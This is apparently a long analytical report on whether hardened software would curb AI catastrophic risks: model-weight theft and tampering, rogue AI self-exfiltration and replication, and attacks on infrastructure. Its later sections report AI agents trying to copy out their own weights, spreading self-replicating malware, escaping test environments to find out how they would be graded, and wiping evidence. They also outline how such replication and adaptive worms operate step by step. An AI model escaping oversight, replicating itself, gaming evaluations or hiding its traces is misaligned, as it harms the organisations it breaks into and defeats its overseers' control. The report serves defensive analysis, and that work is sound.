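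In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US law should treat malicious changes to a model's weights, like theft of the weights, as a critical safety incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, considers how an AI model used inside the company might poison its successors' training data or hide backdoors in code. A human intruder with the same access could do either.

RAND limited its study to theft, so a high RAND security level doesn't guarantee protection against tampering. Some of RAND's defences rely on the size of a frontier model, because terabytes of data leaving a network are easy to notice. But someone who wants to corrupt a model may need to send in only a few small files. Defenders would have to check who can change the code, data and instructions. AI reviewers could help by examining every change, though they would be less helpful if the intruder had already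 corrupted them.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior employees of AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then worked out what it would take to stop each class. The resulting security levels run from SL1 to SL5:

- SL1 should stop amateurs. The company uses modern cloud services, updates its software fairly often and requires more than a password to log in.
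- SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. The weights stay on servers, and outsiders test the company's defences.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an intruder has to defeat two independent layers of security.
- SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, who can carry out more than 100 of them a year. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and there are four independent layers.
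- SL5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Except for copies serving customers, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The levels, especially SL4 and SL5, are therefore best read as informed estimates.

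### Which routes would hardened software close?

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. The table adds a judgement about how hardened software would affect each group.

| Group of routes | Number | Effect of hardened software |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws to run code | 4 | Closes them |
| Stealing or guessing credentials | 4 | Limits how far an intruder can spread, but doesn't stop phishing |
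| Undermining access controls | 4 | Closes coding and encryption flaws, and may expose planted backdoors |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | May expose wrong settings, but not a forgotten copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Closes flaws in AI software, but doesn't stop imitation of a model from its answers |
| Reaching isolated networks and eavesdropping | 3 | Closes some ways onto the network, but not wiretaps |
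| Physical access | 7 | Very little |
| Suppliers | 3 | Helps check suppliers' code, but not their staff or equipment |
| Bribery, extortion and planted staff | 5 | Very little |

By this sorting, eight of the 38 routes depend mainly on software flaws and another six partly do. The other 24 would stay mostly open. RAND warns that extra spending on one group doesn't make up for gaps in another, so a laboratory with perfect code could still have its weights stolen by a bribed engineer.

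A simple count understates the value of good software, however, because attackers usually combine routes. RAND describes how hackers broke into the password company LastPass. They used a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer to record the employee's typing and steal a password. The software's maker had released a patch more than two years earlier. Although the hackers used a stolen credential, installing the patch would have blocked this route to it. In the 2022 Uber breach, by contrast, the attacker got in by deceiving an employee and needed no software flaw.

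Good software can also limit what a dishonest employee can do. As an invented example, suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the secure area. Copying everything would take about 23 days even if the employee used the whole connection, which would give monitors time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would hamper legitimate work and do little good. A laboratory has to build this kind of targeted defence for itself, and fixing bugs in the world's browsers won't produce it.

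### What level have laboratories reached?

Companies now commonly promise to protect their model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and identifies weight security as a common element. But a policy describes what a company intends to do, and is weak evidence of whether its security would stop a determined attacker.

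It also matters which attackers a developer promises to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced stronger controls against weight theft under ASL-3, the company's own standard for more dangerous models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had changed the standard to exclude any insider who was either sophisticated or controlled by a state. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both. The change may have been an honest description of what the company could achieve, but it left out some of the most likely thieves. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version brought insider threats back into scope, recommended that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and named RAND's SL4 security level.

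Two months later Anthropic admitted finding errors in its security processes while developing Mythos Preview. The company didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the clearest overall estimate, placing frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can resist criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders but not the leading state hackers. The estimate is an outside judgement rather than the result of an inspection, and it averages over companies whose security may differ widely. Most other public evidence also comes from companies and independent researchers rather than governments.

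Work on SL5 is still at the planning stage. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants from laboratories, chip suppliers, data centres and national security. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for a national programme to reach SL5, partly because AI will make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

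Nevo's concern also affects how far anyone can rely on an SL3 rating. RAND based its attacker classes on what hackers could do in 2024. If AI gives a criminal gang the skills of a good intelligence agency, measures that once stopped criminals may no longer work, even though the laboratory hasn't changed anything. Laboratories therefore need AI-enabled cyberdefense partly to maintain the security level they have already reached.

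### How outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, as Bloomberg reported on 21 April. The Next Web reports that the group used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased models, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group worked out where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

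The break-in may have required very little skill. An outside commentator quoted in Underhill's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (2026) said the group reportedly just changed a model name. Anthropic said it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre.

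In August Anthropic gave more detail about what was probably the same incident, though its account, as The Next Web reports it, doesn't mention the Discord group. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the weights or reached the company's core network.

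Better code would probably have prevented this, if the two accounts describe the same event. The software gave out a key it should have withheld, then accepted it for models the contractors had no permission to use. This resembles the logic bugs that AI finds well once someone tells it the rule, in this case that contractors may use only the models assigned to them. But someone at Anthropic would have had to think of checking the vendor platform against that rule. General defence would have made little difference, because the mistake was in Anthropic's own arrangements rather than in widely used software.

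The case also shows why using a model without permission is less serious than stealing it. Anthropic was able to shut these users out in an hour and a half, which would have been impossible if they had been running the weights on their own machines.

Some people didn't need to break in to use a model without all its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had been off for about 50,000 people on its feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months. Many of the vendors that hired these workers did little screening, and Anthropic said a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one. The company reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. A code check might have caught the setting that switched off the filters, but only better vetting would have kept a dangerous applicant out.

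### Do laboratories benefit when everyone's software improves?

One argument for counting general defence as protection for advanced AI is that laboratories run many of the same operating systems, browsers and cloud programs as everyone else. When Mozilla fixes Firefox or volunteers fix Linux, laboratories benefit too. The fixes also help protect their suppliers and their employees' home computers, which a laboratory's own security team may not be able to inspect.

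Good evidence shows that state hackers rely on flaws in widely used software. RAND explains that they invest heavily in these flaws because they can use the same one against many targets at little extra cost. A 2017 leak showed that the CIA had zero-days for iPhones, Android phones, Windows, Mac and Linux computers, and several common browsers and routers. Unknown attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. An earlier RAND study found that after an exploit developer discovered a zero-day, it typically took five years for someone else to detect it. If AI finds those flaws sooner, spies will lose tools they expected to use for years.

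Removing only some of the flaws could still help a lot. RAND argues that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two. Monitoring and a few layers of security can work when the attacker has only a couple of flaws to use, but an attacker with dozens can break each layer in turn. A laboratory with four layers might therefore become much safer if general defence reduced a state's stock from 50 usable flaws to five, although five could still be enough to break every layer. The laboratory would be safer still if the remaining flaws were in programs it doesn't rely on.

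AI can also supply skills that RAND thought laboratories would need. SL4 calls for a security team that can discover zero-days, and SL5 calls for actively searching for them and formally verifying important hardware. These skills were scarce in 2024. Results from Glasswing and Anthropic's work with Theorem suggest that finding flaws, at least, is now much cheaper, though verifying software libraries is still some way from verifying the hardware in a data centre.

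The best reply is that a leading state doesn't need software flaws. It can recruit an engineer, threaten their family, tamper with equipment before delivery or plant a listening device. RAND identifies eight routes that are probably beyond criminals and other weaker attackers but feasible for leading states. States that lose their zero-days can put more effort into these routes. Such operations take longer, risk exposing agents and are hard to repeat at many laboratories, so closing the software routes still has some value. It would probably do more to reduce the number of attempts than to stop the most important one.

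States may also exploit flaws that defenders have found but not yet patched. RAND notes that Chinese law requires researchers to tell the government about zero-days before they tell the software's maker, and that the government reportedly uses this information in attacks. Spies also have reason to steal lists of unpatched flaws, such as the one from Glasswing's open-source scan, which would give them a good supply of zero-days.

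General defence does even less for research secrets than for weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques that make AI training more efficient. An employee may be able to pass on such a technique from memory, which is impossible with a terabyte of weights. The experts consulted for the paper thought attackers of every class could readily exploit human and organisational weaknesses. A rival who learned enough of these techniques could train a comparable model without access to the original.

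### Could the thief just wait?

The most serious doubt about weight security is that it may only delay thieves briefly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If those gaps persist, a criminal who can't steal today's best model could download one about as capable within the year.

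A made-up example shows how much this reduces the benefit. Suppose criminals' access to a certain AI ability adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the risk of a critical incident, or 4 points over ten years. If preventing a theft only delays that access by six months, it removes 0.2 points, a twentieth of the total. Even during those six months, people who wanted dangerous help might have other options. Anthropic listed several in 2025, including tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards and abusing the exemptions given to trusted users. It considered all of these, and weight theft, unlikely to succeed.

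The example assumes that every month is equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. The first months after a new ability appears may be the most dangerous, because defenders haven't prepared. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and a theft in the first week would have ended that head start. Keeping the weights safe for another four to seven months helps much more if people use the time to install fixes, but Glasswing's backlog suggests they often can't.

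A lead of a few months may also matter a lot in a race. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, four months of progress cuts the required computing power by about 30%, and seven months by about 45%. A rival with plenty of chips could make up that difference fairly easily. The lead would matter more if AI systems began to speed up AI research substantially, because whoever had the better model would also improve faster.

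A thief might also gain more than the gap between public models suggests, because laboratories keep some models to themselves. In August, Anthropic disclosed one, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Open-weight developers may stop publishing models as dangerous as the best closed ones, because of regulation or their own caution. Anyone who failed to steal a model would then have to wait longer for a comparable open one, so weight security would matter more.

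For now, general defence seems to work best against the thieves who gain least from stealing model weights. Criminals and terrorists rely heavily on known flaws and stolen passwords, but many of them could wait for a free model. A state competing to lead in AI has more reason to want the weights immediately, and it has the spies and money to get around secure software. General defence therefore probably removes only a small part of the catastrophic risk from weight theft. Targeted measures such as vetting staff, isolating the weights and limiting how fast data can leave should do more, because they also work against attackers who don't need a software flaw.

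Waiting for an open-weight copy doesn't help an attacker who wants to corrupt the particular model that a government or a million programmers already trust. They have to get into the systems of the developer, a supplier or a customer. Hardened software may therefore help more against tampering than against theft, provided that the developer also checks its training data and controls which employees can change the model.

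## Would it stop a rogue AI from escaping and copying itself?

An AI system could also copy its own weights out of its developer's control, which is called self-exfiltration. In rogue replication, a system outside anyone's control obtains computers and runs copies of itself on them. Hardened software would make both more difficult, mainly by leaving the system fewer machines to break into, but it would do much less to stop the system from renting machines.

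### Four events that people call an escape

Headlines use "escape" and "going rogue" for events with very different consequences. In October 2026, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished four of them: breaking into other systems, breaking out of a test environment, fully escaping with the model's weights, and infiltration from inside.

An AI agent (a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own) may break into another organisation's computers while its developer is still running it. It may also break out of a test environment and reach systems its testers meant to keep off-limits. In both cases the developer can end the incident by switching the agent off. After a full escape the developer can't do this, because a copy of the model's weights is running on machines the developer doesn't control.

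In an infiltration, the weights stay in the laboratory, but the AI gets a copy of itself running there without the usual monitoring. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a model that runs without its developer's safety measures, whether inside the company or outside it. An infiltrator has some advantages over an escaped model because it doesn't have to move terabytes past the limits on outgoing data, and it can use some of the best chips in the world. The laboratory's own security is the only defense against it. An AI that only misuses permissions its developer gave it doesn't have to break in.

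### The steps of rogue replication

The research group METR described rogue replication as a separate threat in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's idea as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table splits this into five steps and adds a judgement about what hardened software does at each.

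| Step | What hardened software does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Get out of the laboratory | Removes flaws in the servers that hold the weights | Using permissions the system already has, or persuading an employee |
| Obtain computers | Leaves fewer machines to break into | Renting machines, or using devices that nobody updates |
| Run copies | Almost nothing | Installing ordinary AI software |
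| Earn or steal money | Protects accounts that a thief would reach through a flaw | Fraud and paid work |
| Resist shutdown | Makes it harder to return to machines that defenders have cleaned | Spreading copies across many companies and countries |

An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, since they are already public. A closed frontier model would first have to copy its weights out of its developer's systems, and being able to do so doesn't mean it would try. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an older model, tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Air and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication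 in its tests, even though the models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

A more recent test involved ordinary malware rather than model weights. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes how Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a shared program and told each to translate it into a different language. The agents ended up using self-replicating malware on one another. So an agent may spread software across machines because doing so helps with a task, even if it has no settled aim of surviving. Rogue replication seems more likely to begin this way than with a plan to escape.

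### Computers for rent

A rogue AI could rent a computer instead of hacking into one. Cloud companies rent out machines with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, to customers who can open an account and pay. Air and colleagues put the price of renting one GPU that can run a 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. An agent that earns or steals that much can keep one copy of such a model running. A frontier model would cost far more because it may need specialised equipment and many more chips.

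In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, taking model weights, copying them to new machines and staying on those machines. The best models UK AISI tested consistently did well at obtaining computers, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but still struggled to install copies and keep access to them.

According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has suggested that a self-replicating AI might pay its costs by selling its work on a freelancing site. It might also steal people's login details for commercial AI services and use those instead of running its own weights. An AI that relies on stolen accounts is easier to stop, since the AI company can close them.

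Fixing software flaws would prevent some of the thefts, but a rogue AI could still earn money from freelance work and rent computing power. The useful defences here are checking the identity of new cloud customers, detecting stolen payment cards and monitoring for unusual use. AI can help with all of these, but they have little in common with finding bugs in browsers. They can also fail if a single provider is careless, because a rogue AI needs only one that will rent to it.

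### What the replication experiments tested

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested the copying step on its own in 2025. According to Air and colleagues, Pan's team gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, direct access to the target machine. The agent made a working copy of itself 70% of the time. It didn't have to break into anything, so the result doesn't help us judge whether hardened software would stop a rogue AI.

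Air and colleagues, publishing through the AI safety group Palisade Research, included the break-in in their test. They gave an agent the address of a server running a small web application with one easy flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a password, log in, copy about 119 gigabytes of model weights to the server and start a working model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% over a similar period. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of an open-weight Qwen model.

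The rise from 6% to 81% might suggest that the models became much better hackers, but the counts for each stage rule that out:

| Claude model | Took control of the server | Copied the weights to it | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 runs | 8 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 32 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |

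Opus 4 got into the server every time but failed at moving the files and starting the model. Those steps are ordinary system administration, and its successors got better at them. None of the three models would have reached those steps if the server hadn't had the flaw. As models master the rest of the process, breaking in becomes the main obstacle, so hardened software matters more now than it did in 2025.

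Copies can also make further copies. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. That was one successful chain, and the researchers had put each target at a known address. In a separate series of tests, a larger Qwen model produced working copies in 19% of runs at the first link, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those chances are independent, an agent with one try at each link would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts.

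Security experts have objected that the targets were too easy to break into. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told The Guardian that the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, Futurism reports. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues concede that their servers were easy targets, with no web application firewall, no limits on repeated requests and no intrusion detection, and that real web applications rarely expose login passwords so conveniently.

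O'Reilly's second point holds for an accountancy firm but less well for the machines a rogue AI would most want. Sending 119 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about 16 minutes, and companies that own servers with powerful GPUs often move files of that size. The agents also sometimes downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the previous machine. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, while each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Defenders could detect intrusions much sooner by watching for unexpected AI models on their GPU servers.

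### A worm that works out its own attacks

A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. WannaCry carried a fixed set of exploits, so owners could stop it by patching the flaws it used. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine it reaches. It also needs fewer large transfers than Palisade's agents, because only captured machines with a GPU run the model, and weaker devices send their queries to those machines.

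The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained high-level access to 23 of them and copied itself to 20, or about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. The worm also read published warnings about three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, and used them to exploit those flaws. No single patch will stop a worm like this, and owners who take weeks to install patches give it plenty of time to attack.

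The researchers put common vulnerabilities on the test network's machines, so the 62% can't be a forecast for a well-kept network. But they also deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, which a criminal would add. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that old defences still break the worm's paths: dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching. These general defences work whether the worm was launched by a criminal or by an AI acting on its own, which is an advantage over measures that depend on a model's motives.

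Neither Palisade nor the Toronto group measured how much the spread would slow with better security. Someone could measure this by running the same worm on networks with different levels of patching and monitoring. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network, so defenders may soon be able to run that experiment.

### Anthropic's warning about cheap devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI models might soon copy themselves without access to a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so they would need about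 43 minutes to write 750 words.

Anthropic tested replication on eight simulated Android devices with a maintenance connection that required no password. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other, but it did so by installing a much smaller model on them. GLM-5.2 itself takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate, powerful server. Models small enough for such devices could do many of the steps individually but couldn't reliably finish the sequence. Anthropic projected that they would be able to by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

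Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of CSET thought the scenario reasonable to consider after the summer's incidents but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin is right about the present danger, but the experiment is more worrying as a warning about where defences are weakest. Requiring a password would have stopped the spread in Anthropic's test, but nobody can count on the makers of $55 TV boxes to fix the ones already in people's homes. If small models become capable enough, they will spread most easily on the devices that general defence is slowest to protect.

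### Would copies multiply faster than defenders remove them?

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections. For a rogue AI, new copies can come from hacked machines and from rented ones:

**new copies per copy = (suitable machines it tries × share it can break into × chance of starting a working copy) + machines it can rent**

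As an invented example, suppose each copy tries 200 suitable machines before defenders find it. If it can break into 1% of them and starts a working copy on 60% of those, it makes 1.2 new copies by hacking, on average, and the population grows. If better software halves the share it can break into, the average falls to 0.6 and the population dies out. Finding each copy twice as fast has the same effect, because the copy then has time to try only 100 machines.

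Suppose each copy also earns enough to rent half a machine. With hardened software, the total is then 0.6 plus 0.5, or 1.1, so the population grows again. Stopping that growth would depend partly on cloud companies refusing or detecting such customers.

Hardening therefore has its largest effect when the number of new copies each copy makes is close to one. If each copy would otherwise make ten more, halving that to five only slows the growth. Nobody knows the real number. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Palisade's public simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which means the population doubled about every 53 minutes. But the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in the experiment, and Palisade calls its result an upper limit. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would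 be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable.

Anthropic expects hypothetical replicators on cheap devices to double in number over days rather than minutes. If they doubled every three days, one copy would take about two months to become a million. Defenders could do a lot in that time, but some devices would stay infected as long as people kept them plugged in. Anthropic advises hardening systems but also preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*).

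Even a million copies wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe. Small models running on televisions, taking most of an hour to write a page, could slow down many of those devices, and a coordinated attack by them might be large enough to count as a critical incident. Existential risk would require systems that could do lasting damage to humanity, and most models that fit on such devices are far from capable of that. A future system that could plan, earn money and hack better than people would be much more dangerous if it spread as widely.

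### The incidents of 2026: poor security or poor alignment?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to find out how the test would grade them. Hugging Face's own security team eventually detected and stopped the intrusion (Bloch, 2026).

Other developers and testers then reported incidents too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the UK AI Security Institute found that agents it was testing had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence, according to Fortune (2026). According to a reader's summary posted under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs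 Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), human vigilance and the defences of outside platforms helped to stop the agents. Some agents simply used up their computing allowance.

In these incidents, agents broke into systems or escaped the environments meant to contain them. No agent is publicly known to have taken its own weights with it, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about rogue replication.

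Many security professionals saw basic negligence by developers, who had given skilled hacking agents weak boundaries and too little supervision. Anthropic's explanation of its own cases fits this view. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the model did have access, and it treated real companies as part of the exercise. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, took a similar view of the OpenAI case in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*.

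Many AI safety researchers saw the incident as a failure of alignment. The OpenAI agents pursued a good score in a way nobody wanted, and more capable agents with the same habit could do worse. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI was approaching dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares such agents to a genie that grants a wish literally. On this view, a stronger test environment would have contained the behaviour without removing its cause.

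The two readings are compatible, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combined them in a September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security professionals that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and with the safety researchers that the problem is urgent, because security for AI agents isn't solved and will get harder as the agents improve. They recommend investing more in AI control, meaning measures outside the model that limit or monitor what it can do. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to achieve more than one spent on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

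Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and build defences against each. General cyberdefense clearly fits this approach, particularly against malicious users, whom neither alignment nor a developer's controls will stop. They also find the incidents somewhat reassuring, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

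That reassurance is the weakest part of the essay, because people can react only to incidents they discover, and the agents worst at hiding are the easiest to discover. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The agent had no special reason to hide, yet its own developer overlooked the break-in for seven months, so the public record is probably incomplete. A more capable agent that did try to hide might give much less warning.

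A supporter of alignment research could add that control has to work every time, on systems that keep getting better at finding gaps, whereas an agent that wouldn't misuse a gap is safe even when someone makes a mistake. This is a good reason to fund both alignment and control, but it doesn't overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about where the next dollar should go, because companies left known controls unused and nobody yet knows how to produce an agent that can be trusted not to misuse gaps.

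### Does outside security help once the laboratory's has failed?

A rogue AI is easiest to stop inside the laboratory, where the weights are in a few places and one company controls the machines and can switch the system off. Outside, defenders have to protect millions of machines with different owners, and the AI can skip any it can't break into. For a closed frontier model, a dollar spent on isolating the weights should therefore remove more risk than a dollar spent on securing software in general.

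An AI skilled enough to defeat a frontier laboratory's security would probably find most other companies easier to break into. Defences outside the laboratory would then help least when the laboratory's own security was strong, because only a very capable system could have escaped.

But a system may also get out because someone made a mistake, as Anthropic's incidents show. Such a system might be only moderately good at hacking, so ordinary security outside the lab could stop it. Hugging Face removed the agents without needing to understand their motives. Outside security is also the only kind available against agents built on open-weight models, because they don't have to escape from a lab. Stopping these agents is probably its largest contribution against rogue replication today, since people can already launch them on purpose.

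Outside defences are most useful on the few internet-facing servers with GPUs that can run a capable model. The companies that own these servers or rent them out can do the most, because they can patch them first, check who is paying for them and look for models that no customer or employee installed. Hardening ordinary office computers helps less, mainly by giving a worm like Toronto's fewer machines to attack from. These priorities would change if small models became good enough to replicate on cheap devices, because almost every device with an internet connection would then need defending.

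## Would it prevent catastrophic attacks on infrastructure?

Past cyberattacks have caused expensive damage and short blackouts, but never a lasting loss of power or water across a country. AI could make larger attacks possible by doing work that used to require rare specialists, and hardened software would block some of them. But the harm from an attack depends heavily on how long the service stays off, and manual controls and spare equipment probably affect that more than hardened software does.

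### From the office network to the machinery

A power or water company usually has an office network for email and billing, and a control network for the small industrial computers, called controllers, that open valves, start pumps and switch circuits on and off. The two are rarely fully separate, because managers want production data and engineers want to work remotely. An attacker who gets into the office network, for instance by phishing, looks for a connection to the control network.

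*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting company Booz Allen had AI models attempt a full attack on a mock factory with real controllers. The company told the models nothing about the networks except their boundaries. The models met all eight attack goals, and in one run a model got from the outer perimeter into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. One model found a gateway that was already logged in to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to those controllers and, in the model's words, "make the operator screens lie".

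The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, so fixing software flaws alone probably wouldn't have stopped them. Many controllers obey any correctly formed command that reaches them, because their designers assumed only staff could send one. Defenders could use the same models to find default passwords and unnecessary connections, which might protect a utility more than looking for bugs in its controllers.

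To cause lasting harm, an attacker who reaches the controls must still learn what the equipment does in that particular plant and get past devices that shut machinery down when something goes wrong. In Booz Allen's tests, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting once blocked a remote command to start a motor. The models often found another way, but they needed human approval before taking any physical action, and moving a robotic arm is much easier than wrecking a power station.

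The damage must also be hard to undo. Staff can often close an opened circuit breaker within hours, but replacing a large transformer can take a year or more because manufacturers build each one to order. To cause a national disaster, an attacker would have to destroy such equipment at many sites, often with different controllers, before operators could disconnect them.

Hospitals are easier to harm. Doctors depend on office computers for records and test results, so an attacker can delay treatment without reaching any medical devices. Hospitals can keep working with paper records for a while, but more slowly.

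### What hackers have done so far

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment around 2010, is the most ambitious known cyberattack on machinery. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing AI models' hacking abilities, told ChinaTalk in September 2026 that it may be the high-water mark for cyberattacks with strategic effects. He recalled that it disabled a couple of hundred centrifuges, though outside estimates are usually nearer 1,000. The attackers used several zero-days and, as Saxe remembers it, tested the weapon on real centrifuges in the Negev desert, yet Iran kept enriching uranium.

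Saxe also described a Russian attack that cut power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians for about four hours, until grid staff restored it by switching to manual operation. This appears to be the December 2015 attack, which caused the first known blackout by hackers. Another attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

An outage that leaves 200,000 people without power for four hours amounts to 800,000 person-hours. The catastrophic grid attack Van der Merwe describes, which leaves 100 million people without power for a week, would amount to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 21,000 times as much.

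NotPetya did far more economic damage without attacking industrial controls. Russian military hackers released it against Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world, making their computers unusable. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to reach others, so prompt patching would have blocked only one of the ways it spread. Its estimated cost of $10 billion was about 0.01% of world output.

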